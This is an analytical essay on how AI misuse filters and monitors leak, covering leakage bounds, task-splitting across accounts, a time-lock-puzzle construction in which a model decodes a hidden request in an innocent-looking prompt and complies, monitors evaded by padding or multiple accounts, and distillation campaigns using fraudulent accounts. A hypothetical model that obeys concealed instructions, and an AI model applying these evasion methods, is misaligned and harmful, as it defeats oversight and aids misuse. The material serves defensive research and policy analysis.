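The simple total can also be too low. Glukhov and colleagues prove that n answers leak at most nε plus a term for the dependence between answers. For example, a treasure might be buried under one of 1,024 trees, each planted by a different villager. One answer names the villager who planted that tree, and another lists who planted each tree. Either answer alone leaves all 1,024 trees equally likely, so it leaks zero bits. Together they identify the tree and leak 10 bits, all of which fall under the dependence term.

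A filter could close this gap by judging every answer as if the asker already knew whatever would make it most revealing. Nobody could then gain more than ε from an answer, whatever they had heard before, and the limit on total leakage would again be nε. But the filter would have to withhold the planting list from everyone, because somebody might know the villager's name.

Companies can't easily apply a limit to a whole group, because they don't know who is in it. Sun and colleagues distinguish the requests that a service can link to one user from the requests whose answers reach that user. They describe two situations in which the service receives the same requests from the same accounts. In one, the account holders secretly pool their answers, and in the other they are strangers. The service can't distinguish the two situations by analyzing its traffic.

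Sun and colleagues also tested how much this matters in practice, using a monitor that always correctly identified which function each request would supply. When the monitor kept a separate record for each account, it stopped none of the attacks that used a new account for every request. When it kept one record for all users, it stopped every attack but also blocked about 22% of harmless requests for the same functions. Those harmless requests were written for the test, so the rate in real traffic could differ. Monitors that read a user's whole history can still help when a person makes all their requests from one account.

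### The cost to harmless users

Glukhov and colleagues describe a filter that meets a given leakage limit ε by sometimes returning the model's real answer and otherwise returning nothing. The probability of a real answer is ε divided by the most that an unfiltered answer could leak, or 1 if ε is larger than that maximum. If an unfiltered answer could leak up to 5 bits and ε is half a bit, the filter returns a real answer 10% of the time. Harmless users whose questions go through the same filter also get nothing 90% of the time.

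This filter limits the *average* leakage per attempt, so it limits the total only if someone also limits the number of attempts. A user with a 10% chance of getting the full answer on each attempt has a 95% chance of getting it within 29 attempts. To keep the average total leakage across 1,000 attempts to half a bit, the filter would have to answer only one request in 10,000.

A cleverer filter could waste fewer answers, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, for any filter that satisfies ε, the closer a harmless question is to a forbidden one, the less the filter can let the user learn from the answer. Someone asking about bread need not lose any information, but a toxicology student may lose a great deal, since much of what the student wants to know would also help a poisoner.

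### What databases showed earlier

Statistical databases answer questions about groups while trying to keep facts about individuals private. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer that pays for its staff's health care and can see how many employees are receiving cancer treatment. The employer would learn something very private about a new employee if this seemingly harmless count rose by one on the day that person joined.

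An obvious per-query filter is to refuse any count that covers very few people. Dorothy Denning and her colleagues showed in 1979 that this fails against what they called a tracker, a set of permitted questions whose answers together reveal the answer to a forbidden one. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and its database refuses to count fewer than 10 people or more than 990. Someone wants to know whether the firm's only 61-year-old lawyer is receiving cancer treatment. They ask how many employees are either women or 61-year-old lawyers in cancer treatment, then ask the same question with men in place of women. The two counts add up to 1,000 if the lawyer is not in treatment, and to 1,001 if the lawyer is, because the lawyer is then counted twice. Each question covers roughly half the firm, so the filter allows both.

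Another defence is to make every answer slightly wrong. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed how large the errors have to be. Suppose a database holds one private yes-or-no fact about each of n people and reports how many people in any chosen group have a "yes". If the errors in these counts stay well below √n, someone who asks about enough random groups can reconstruct almost the whole database. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, so errors of a few people per count would give very little protection.

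Differential privacy, which grew out of this work, limits how much any one person's record can affect an answer. Changing one record can raise or lower the probability of any given answer by a factor of at most e^ε. This ε measures something different from the leakage limit above, but it adds up in the same way. Probabilities of independent answers multiply, so after n answers the factor can reach e^(nε). Designers therefore set a total, called a privacy budget, divide it among the planned analyses and stop answering when they have used it up.

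Steinke shows that nε is the best possible guarantee if it has to hold without exception. In his example, though, the worst case arises only when the random errors in all n answers fall on the same side, which has probability 1 in 2^n. The guarantee improves if the designer accepts a small chance of a greater loss. According to *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021), the loss then grows roughly with √n as long as n is below 1/ε², so asking a hundred times as many questions increases the loss about tenfold. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) derives a tighter guarantee and gives a series of mechanisms that lose exactly as much privacy as that guarantee allows, so no better general guarantee is possible.

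The slower growth doesn't last. Steinke shows that when the errors are normally distributed, the privacy loss from one answer is too, with a small mean ρ and a variance of 2ρ. Over n independent answers, the mean is nρ and the standard deviation is √(2nρ). The table uses ρ = 0.0001.

| Answers | Average privacy loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 14 |

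Early on, most of the loss is random variation, which grows with the square root of the number of answers because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But each answer also leans slightly towards the truth. These leans add up in proportion to the number of answers, so they eventually make up most of the loss.

A chat model that answers correctly doesn't benefit from cancelling errors, because every relevant answer moves the asker closer to the truth. It is therefore safer to assume that the total leakage through an AI filter grows linearly with the number of queries. A developer could make some answers wrong on purpose, but that would also mislead harmless users.

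Another reason privacy budgets would be harder to apply to chat models is that nobody can calculate how many bits of information a paragraph about chemistry gives an asker, because the number depends on what the asker already knows. The designer of a private database can calculate ε because they choose the size of the random errors. Glukhov and colleagues define the limit for the worst case over a set of possible askers, which is mathematically sound but gives a developer no practical way to measure the leakage.

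### Filters weaker than the model they guard

The discussion so far has assumed that the filter judges every query correctly. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show that, under certain assumptions, a filter with less computing power than the model can't always judge correctly. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which encrypt a message so that anyone can read it after doing a set amount of computing.

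To open the puzzle, a computer squares a number over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two large primes. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so using many computers at once doesn't help. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. With the small primes 7 and 11, n is 77. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2^1024, which leaves a remainder of 16. The maker can instead divide the exponent, 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then compute 2^4 = 16.

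In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of such a puzzle as the key. The result looks like random digits. The attacker then has a text generator write an innocent prompt, using those digits in place of the generator's random choices of words. The finished prompt looks like any other the generator might produce. The model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and complies with it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

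The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles really do take as long to solve as cryptographers believe.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and can't see inside it while it is in use. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, because a developer who had a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead of the model.
- Harmless prompts vary enough to hide a message in their wording.
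- The model looks for hidden messages and carries them out.

The last assumption is the most restrictive. Ball and colleagues prove that such a model could exist, but acknowledge that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later become real ones, such as a flaw that let a thief take more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016. This is a good reason to be cautious about a model from an untrusted source, whose maker could have built in a secret way to receive instructions, but it is very weak evidence about an ordinary user typing requests into a commercial chat model. The theorem includes no success rate or number of attempts, and it doesn't imply that any model now on sale would respond to such a prompt.

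Developers can also filter a model's answers, which may catch harm that a filter on requests missed. In a second theorem, Ball and colleagues prove that filters on answers can fail too, even when they have more computing time than the model. But the theorem concerns answers whose harm is hidden in a puzzle. Ball and colleagues note that a filter on answers is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, as it would be in plain instructions for a weapon. The theorem applies better to something like a long business plan whose harmful consequences nobody can foresee by reading it.

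Ball and colleagues conclude that outside filters can't guarantee safety and that the model itself has to exercise judgment. Their assumptions don't cover the probe in Anthropic's newest classifier system, which reads the model's internal activity. If a model decoded a hidden request, that activity might contain some trace of it, but neither their theorem nor Anthropic's tests show that a probe would find it.

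### Public knowledge, long answers and missing knowledge

Some of what a filter withholds is already in libraries and on the web, so the goal should be to limit how much the model adds to what a person could do without it, rather than to prevent all leakage. The measure that Glukhov and colleagues use starts from what the asker already believes and doesn't account for what the asker could easily look up, so it can overstate the harm. A developer could correct for this by comparing the asker with someone who has a search engine and a few hours to use it.

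Public knowledge makes many leaks unimportant, but it can also make the remaining information harder to protect, because a few answers may be enough to supply what is missing. Suppose 35 of the 40 bits in the earlier example are public. At half a bit per answer, an asker can get the other 5 in ten queries instead of 80.

Another reply is that serious harm usually takes long, detailed answers, which classifiers catch more reliably than stray facts. Anthropic's 2025 bounty gives this some support, since participants got harmful answers to single questions but never to all ten. The bit-by-bit method also becomes impractically slow for long answers. But in the experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues, the long and difficult parts were harmless, so their length gave no grounds for blocking them. Long answers help the filter only if the detail itself is specific to the harm.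 It is unclear how often that is true for biological or chemical weapons, and tests on programming tasks can't settle it.

The most direct response is to leave the knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and removed documents about hazardous biology from the training data of some of them. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, which was 8.42% of the main training set. In the last stage of training, a less strict version used a classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

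The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On WMDP's biology questions they did much worse, as O'Brien and colleagues intended, and scored no better than chance when the prompt left out the multiple-choice options. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for 10,000 more steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text, but the filtered models still resisted. Safeguards that developers add after the main training typically fail within a few hundred steps of such training, because the model still contains the knowledge.

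A model can't leak facts it never learned, but it can use them if someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers. When they supplied the relevant summary with each question, the models trained on filtered data answered well. They point out that this may not help an attacker much, since a person who can find the right document could read it. It would help more if the attacker couldn't understand the document. Adding circuit breaking, a form of later training that disrupts the model's processing of forbidden topics, stopped the models from using the summaries. No defence they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

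The models in these experiments were small, handled only text and had no training as chat assistants. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it learned, and O'Brien and colleagues call for tests of filtering on larger models. Also, 10,000 steps is not much training for anyone who already has the equipment. Good data may be the bigger obstacle, as the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. Filtering also suits precise knowledge better than behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the models were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour.

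Removing knowledge from a model also takes it away from scientists with a legitimate use for it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that hosts its own model could keep the sensitive documents in a separate library and let the model consult it only for trusted users. The model would not consult the library for other users, however many questions they asked. The company would still have to decide whom to trust, and a trusted user could pass the answers on.

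## Counting a user's attempts instead of judging each one

A developer must keep records of its users to cap their attempts. Without records, it can only make each attempt less likely to succeed. A rate limit restricts how many requests an account may send in an hour or a day. A sequence monitor reads many requests together and flags the account if they add up to something harmful. Staff or software review the flagged accounts, and the developer bans those it believes are misusing the model. An identity check ties an account to a real person or organisation, making it harder to return under another name after a ban. The Great Firewall's temporary blocks work on the same principle, but they expire within minutes.

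### How a ban changes the arithmetic

Suppose each attempt can end in three ways. It succeeds with chance p, it leads to a ban with chance d, or it draws an ordinary refusal and the user can try again. Let s be the chance that a new account succeeds before a ban. Either the first attempt succeeds, or it draws a refusal and the user is back at the start, so

s = p + (1 − p − d)s, which gives s = p/(p + d).

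If p is 0.1% and d is 5%, s is about 2%. The user needs 51 accounts on average for one success, and 152 for a 95% chance of at least one.

The average number of attempts per success is still 1,000, the same as without bans. However, the user now has to spread them over 51 accounts, at about 20 attempts each. A program can send 1,000 requests for almost nothing, but 51 accounts may be expensive. The next table keeps d at 5% and shows the average cost of one success at three invented prices.

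| Per-attempt success rate | Accounts per success | At $1 an account | At $20 | At $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | $1.50 | $30 | $300 |
| 1% | 6 | $6 | $120 | $1,200 |
| 0.1% | 51 | $51 | $1,020 | $10,200 |
| 0.01% | 501 | $501 | $10,020 | $100,200 |

The number of accounts per success is 1 + d/p, so for small p, halving p helps about as much as doubling d. Bans also make a better filter more useful. A tenfold cut in p makes a program run ten times as long, and with bans the user must also buy nearly ten times as many accounts. But if accounts are free and a program can open them, the last column is irrelevant and needing 501 accounts is hardly an obstacle.

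Bans are much weaker against someone who already has a universal jailbreak. If the jailbreak works 90% of the time and d is still 5%, each account yields 18 answers on average before the ban. But a search for one that takes 20,000 attempts would use up about 1,000 accounts, unless the attacker can practise on a system that doesn't ban anyone, as the British government's testers could.

### Slow reviews and wrongful bans

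The formula assumes that a ban takes effect at once. If someone has to review the account first, the user can keep trying in the meantime. The next table again uses a p of 0.1% and a 5% chance that a given attempt triggers the review.

| Further attempts before the ban | Chance that an account succeeds | Accounts per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 51 |
| 100 | 11% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 64% | 1.6 |

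A rate limit of 100 requests a day does little by itself to stop a patient user. Combined with a review that takes a day, it limits the user to about 100 attempts before the review is finished, which keeps the defence in the second row of the table instead of the third.

Faster and stricter bans remove more innocent users. Suppose an honest customer sends 1,000 requests a month and the monitor wrongly flags one request in 10,000. If a single flag means a ban, 9.5% of honest customers lose their accounts every month, which no company could accept. Waiting for a third flag within the month cuts that share to about 0.015%, a factor of about 600. It also helps attackers, but by a much smaller factor. An attacker whose attempts each have a 5% chance of being flagged then succeeds with 5.8% of accounts, and needs 17 accounts per success instead of 51.

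That trade-off looks so good because the example treats false flags as random, but in practice they cluster on certain kinds of work. A security specialist whose requests set off the monitor 1% of the time would collect about ten flags a month and almost certainly lose the account under a three-flag rule. No threshold fixes this, because the specialist's record may look much like an attacker's.

An identity check lets the developer find out who the specialist is, allow them more, and still withdraw access later. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (previously titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) suggest that model providers could draw on the rules that require banks to identify their customers. If a ban really applied to the person rather than the account, an attacker with the figures above would get only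 one 2% chance.

But impostors also seek special access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited the routes for education, security research and start-ups. The company has since tightened verification for all three.

### Monitors that read one user's history

To ban the right accounts, a developer needs a monitor that recognises misuse across a series of requests, even when each one looks harmless. Brown and colleagues tested such requests using 50 biology questions that leading models mostly refuse and weak models get wrong. An uncensored weak model split each question into innocent-looking parts, put them to a strong model and combined the answers. Against GPT-5, asking directly produced the right choice 1.3% of the time, the best of four jailbreaks 18.7%, and an improved version of the splitting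 method 50.6%.

The area under the curve, or AUC, measures detection as the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, a classifier that reads one prompt at a time, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the split-up questions. Training it on examples of each attack raised these to 0.89 and 0.76.

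The researchers then simulated users with between 10 and 400 past queries. A monitor that read only the most recent queries worked until the attacker added enough harmless ones that it no longer read the suspicious ones. So the researchers kept a buffer of each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model judge the buffer as a whole. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With the trained Llama Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, perhaps because a small classifier is poor at reasoning over a long list.

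Even with an AUC of 0.86, the monitor rates an innocent user as more suspicious than a guilty one about one time in seven, and padding raised the false positives of every classifier tested. But the harmless users in the test were asking for parts of other questions about dangerous biology, so most real customers should be easier to clear.

Chen, Joshi and colleagues took a simpler approach in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). Their monitor rereads the conversation as it grows and judges the tasks as a whole. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi tested 17 set-ups, including a monitor of this kind, on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of agents at work. With false alarms held to 10% of harmless transcripts, the sequential monitor caught 96% of the split-up attacks, compared with 78% for a monitor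 that saw only the agent's latest message.

Its timing was much worse. Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch of each transcript between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. The sequential monitor's first flag fell inside that stretch in only 17% of attacks, compared with 50% for the best set-up. Nearly all the rest came too early, often during harmless preparatory work. The sequential monitor also failed on instructions that outsiders had planted in what the agent read, with an AUC of 0.52. Telling it to judge the agent's actions instead of the tasks' content raised the AUC to 0.985.

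Most of the models used as monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because nothing harmful happened. That seems wrong for a defence that counts attempts, since a run of refused requests is evidence that someone keeps trying. Treating a flag as a false positive makes more sense after a single refusal, when it could send a curious user's conversation to a human reviewer needlessly.

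Cost was once a good reason not to run such monitors on everything. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and carries its memory from one word fragment to the next. When the researchers set it to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful segments, compared with 72.7% for a large language model reading the text. With 64 simultaneous users, it reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6%, though it needed an extra graphics processor. Its memory covers a single session, so it keeps no record of a user's attempts in earlier sessions.

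Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much an attacker gains by starting new sessions. They tested two harmful projects, one of them a phishing kit, on nine models in 1,080 runs. The average success rate was 18.7% when the whole project went into one prompt, 26% when the parts were sent one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a new session. Some models, including GPT-5.4, were no easier to misuse this way.

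The monitor records what users have obtained, regardless of what they say they want. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. After every session, a language model identifies which of these components appeared in the answers and adds them to a permanent record for that user. When the record contains a large enough share of the components for any one attack, the monitor flags the user. Harmless sessions add nothing to the record, so users cannot push out old evidence by padding their history with them.

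Across 336 scenarios, the tick list caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. A third monitor, which kept the 20 most suspicious messages much as Brown and colleagues' buffer does, caught 72.0%. In a separate test, copying one attack session 25 times filled the third monitor's memory with duplicates and cut its detection rate from 59% to 43%. The tick list's rate fell less, from 73% to 66%. Its main weakness is that it can only recognise attacks that an expert has already broken down into parts.

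None of these monitors is accurate enough to ban people automatically. If half of the 336 scenarios were harmless, Isak and Dressman's results imply that about 3.6% of the harmless ones set off a flag. At the same rates, a monitor on a service with a million users, 100 of them malicious, would catch 75 attackers and flag about 36,000 innocent people. Checking all the flagged accounts at ten minutes each would take about 6,000 hours.

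### Monitors that read across accounts

All of these monitors fail if the attacker uses a different account for each part of the task. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes such an attack and a defence against it. In the attack, a weak model planned how to complete a set of hacking exercises and used separate accounts to give a stronger model narrow, ordinary-looking jobs. The weak model solved between 36.7% and 40% of the exercises this way, but none on its own. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor that almost always caught task-splitting within one conversation caught the multi-account version only about 20% of the time.

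The defence works in stages:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each request for suspicion.
2. The system converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from any account.
3. When a group has accumulated enough suspicion, or a single request looks bad enough, a language model reads the worst examples together and decides whether they belong to one campaign.

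About 99% of requests never reach the slow third stage. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of attacks and the best standard monitor caught 55%, at a false alarm rate of 1.47% of harmless conversations. To catch 85% of attacks, the system had to refuse something in 4.3% of harmless conversations, while the standard monitor had to do so in 9%. The system's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a commercial service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

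More surprisingly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks during two months of testing. Six attackers who could see its scores made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. The monitor caught them because people who keep trying tend to reuse variations of the same idea, even after they switch accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Repetition helps a user get past a per-query filter, but it also gives this kind of monitor more evidence, and d rises as the attempts accumulate. Attackers could delay detection by changing their vocabulary enough to spread one campaign over several groups, and the designers adjusted the system in response.

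Linking accounts raises d and also lets one ban lead to an attacker's other accounts. In the earlier example, an attacker with 51 separate accounts has a 64% chance of at least one success. If the first ban exposes the other 50, perhaps because they share a payment card, the attacker's overall chance is 2%, the same as with a single account.

### The campaigns to copy Claude

The largest known test of account-level defences involved distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Companies do this legitimately with their own models, but in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

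Most of the questions would have been unobjectionable coming from anyone else, so a refusal filter had no reason to block them. Anthropic instead noticed that variations on one prompt were arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The accounts in the DeepSeek campaign sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Anthropic also used internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and tips from other companies, and it traced some accounts to individual researchers.

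Anthropic's detection work was impressive but late. It caught the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign still reached 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. The published totals don't show how much each company had taken when Anthropic first noticed its campaign, so outsiders can't tell how much the bans prevented.

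They do allow a rough estimate of d. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. Even if every account ended in a ban, the average chance of a ban was only about 0.15% per exchange. An ordinary rate limit would hardly have mattered either. At 100 requests per account per day, 24,000 accounts together could complete 16 million exchanges in a week.

Distillation continued after the disclosure. In June, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, an average of more than 1,100 per account (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic had named seven Chinese laboratories, and one Alibaba operation had reached 151 million exchanges, though that figure comes second-hand from ClawBeat's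 *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The rising totals may partly reflect better detection, so they don't prove that the defences were getting worse.

The attributions are Anthropic's own, and it competes with the companies it accused. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a Chinese industry researcher, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry. He disputes Anthropic's motive and the label it used more than the number of accounts it reported. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, later made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*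 (2026).

### Resellers and shared answers

Much of the copying went through resellers, which buy access to American models and sell it to customers the developers would not accept. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each account Anthropic banned. The network mixed the copying with unrelated requests from other customers. Padding with harmless queries also weakened Brown and colleagues' monitor, but here those queries came from real people, so banning an account cuts them off too.

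Resellers also undermine the price calculation. The American agencies describe companies that bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams, and used software that switched to another route whenever a developer blocked one. ClawBeat mentions stolen credit cards and access keys. An attacker using a stolen key pays nothing, and the ban falls on the customer whose key was stolen.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with more traffic than one person could plausibly generate. They also want developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records, since an operation spread over several providers may look small to each. They further recommend giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers. This would also work against people who retry a filter, because they would stop at an answer that only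 looks like a success. But an honest customer under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing it, and could not appeal. The agencies add that the people running some of the campaigns already check the quality of the answers to detect such measures.

A ban can't reach someone who never had an account. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct attacks easier to stop than the purchase of other people's conversations. Similarly, once a user obtains a forbidden answer through one of 51 accounts, they can pass it to any number of people with clean records.

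### What the developer has to keep

A monitor can count only what the developer records. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer deletes their requests almost immediately, often because the requests contain medical or legal secrets. This leaves no past requests for a long-term monitor to check. The developer could instead keep a short summary, such as Isak and Dressman's list of ticks, which takes up little space and contains none of the customer's words. But the summary would still be a permanent record of what each customer had asked the AI to make. An attacker who obtained such a contract, or stole a key from a company that had one, could also exploit whatever the summary left out.

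Counting attempts also puts users who aren't attackers under surveillance. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor in those terms, and warn that their high AUC scores don't mean such systems are ready to control real traffic. Reading across accounts is more intrusive than reading one person's history, because it compares strangers' conversations and can draw someone into an investigation for asking something similar to what an attacker asked. The developer can reduce the intrusion by having software do nearly all the reading and deleting what it doesn't flag. But deleting sooner also shortens the period over which attempts can be counted, and an attacker who knows how long that period is can wait until it has passed.

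## What web filters predict about AI filters, and who bears the cost

The Great Firewall misses about a quarter of forbidden requests, yet only a few percent of people in China get around it. An AI developer might hope that similarly few users would get around an imperfect AI filter. The table compares the main cases.

| Filter | What it blocks | Missed per attempt | Who gets through | Penalty for a failed attempt | What one success yields |
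|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's keyword filter | Political material on foreign sites | 25% of requests | 0.4% to about 3% of people, mostly by VPN | 90 seconds without that server | One page, or most blocked sites with a VPN |
| Home and school filters | Pornography | 9–13% of sites | Unknown | Usually none | One site |
| US age checks | Pornography sites | About 98% of sites, with a VPN | Unknown; adults kept 59% of their time on complying sites | None | Nearly every checked site |
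| Australia's under-16 rules | Social media accounts | Unknown | 42% of children aged 10 to 15 still had an account | None for the child | An account, until the next check |
| Anthropic's 2025 prototype | Weapons questions | 0.5% of testers' queries | Unknown; none of 183 testers got all ten answers | A refusal | One answer |
| Fable 5's July classifier | One hacking technique | Under 1% | Unknown | An answer from a weaker model | Possibly too little detail to help |

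The miss rates can't be used to rank the filters because they measure different things. For example, the rate for China's filter is a share of ordinary test requests, while the rate for the prototype is a share of queries that people wrote to beat it. Nobody appears to have published the share of AI users who get past a filter. Web filters therefore provide the best evidence of how a whole population responds to a leaky filter, while the AI tests mostly involve people with a reason to break one.

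### A low rate and a determined user

A leaky filter can stop most people because most people don't persist. In Chen and Yang's Beijing experiment, fewer than 5% of the students who received only a free circumvention tool used it to read foreign news, according to SCCEI. The news also spread poorly. A student whose roommate read foreign news sites and knew about a censored event was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. In Chen and Yang's simulation, censorship survived when many more students had access, but not when a campaign also made them all want to use it.

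AI developers can expect a similarly low circumvention rate, since few of their users want help with a weapon. But the rate can be low even if the filter rarely stops those who do. Suppose a million people face a filter that misses 25% of attempts. Of these people, 950,000 never try to get past it, 40,000 try once and 10,000 try 20 times. About 10,000 of those who try once succeed, along with nearly all of those who try 20 times. The circumvention rate is therefore only 2%, even though someone who tries 20 times has a 99.7% chance of success.

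A filter that misses only 2.5% of attempts would cut the circumvention rate to 0.5%. The persistent users, who try 20 times, would still have a 40% chance of getting through, and could raise it above 99% by trying 200 times.

At China's estimated circumvention rates of 0.4% to 3%, between 4,000 and 30,000 of a million users would get through. A government that wants to keep foreign news from the general public can tolerate that many readers, but it is far too many if one person can do the damage. Even if only one in 10,000 of those who got through intended serious harm, there would be between 0.4 and 3 such people on average. The rate can also be low when a filter stops none of the people it is meant to stop. If 100 of the million users want a weapon and all 100 get the answers they need, the circumvention rate is 0.01%.

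Small obstacles are also poor at stopping people who want something every day, as Australia's teenagers showed. With an AI filter, most of those people may be harmless. A programmer who is blocked halfway through fixing code has a much stronger reason to reword the request than someone who asked about explosives out of curiosity.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A working VPN usually gives a user access to much more blocked material than one forbidden answer from an AI does. Many people in China buy access through "airports", underground services that sell subscriptions to proxy servers. Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, surveyed 1,667 people who get round the firewall and found that 55% used airports. Those who used only airports paid a median of $2.80 a month. The sample came from circumvention forums, so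 it represents committed users better than casual ones.

Habib and colleagues tested 15 airports (subscription proxy services) for censorship and found that 12 blocked Falun Gong sites and nine blocked overseas news outlets. But subscribers can, without further effort, open most of the sites that the web filter blocks, because the seller maintains the servers and replaces those that stop working. The nearest equivalent for an AI user is a universal jailbreak that someone else has already found.

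Web users may also risk punishment. Serious penalties for using a VPN have been rare in China, but a timeline in China Digital Times' *【立此存照】“使用即违法”* (2026) suggests that institutions have become stricter since September. Colleges have warned students that they could lose a scholarship or a postgraduate place if they have a record of circumvention. A medical university publicised the case of a student who received 12 months' probation for repeated use and sharing screenshots. In its weekly digest, *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026), China Digital Times concludes from tender documents that the emphasis seems to be moving from blocking people to catching them.

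The timeline relies on posts from a single social media account, some of them from anonymous students, so it doesn't show how common such penalties are. An AI user who fails to get past a filter usually gets only a refusal, though they could lose their account or, at worst, face a police investigation. Fear of punishment therefore probably lowers the circumvention rate in China more than it would for an AI filter.

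Attempts to get past a filter are also easier to automate usefully with AI than with the web. Someone looking for one blocked page gains little from a program that requests it 10,000 times, especially if each block cuts off access to the server for 90 seconds. But a program that sends a chat model 10,000 versions of a question may find one that works, and software can sort the answers.

The developer has an advantage too, because it can read every query and change the filter for all its users at once. China's censors have to recognise encrypted traffic and shut down the sellers of circumvention services, known as "airports", one by one. Habib and colleagues found 3,431 active airports. Anthropic had a new classifier ready less than three weeks after it learned of Amazon's technique, and Fable 5 users could not keep the old one.

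### Models that come without a provider

That control disappears with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A user who meets a filter elsewhere can switch to a model that has none, just as people could switch to pornography sites that ignored American age-check laws. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

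Safeguards hardly slowed the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusal in a few more attempts. CAISI (2026), AISI's American counterpart, found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. This resistance matters little to someone who runs a private copy, because they can get round the safeguards even if the model resists jailbreak prompts. Nobody monitors their requests, and nobody can ban them or patch their copy.

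The substitute is also inexpensive. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

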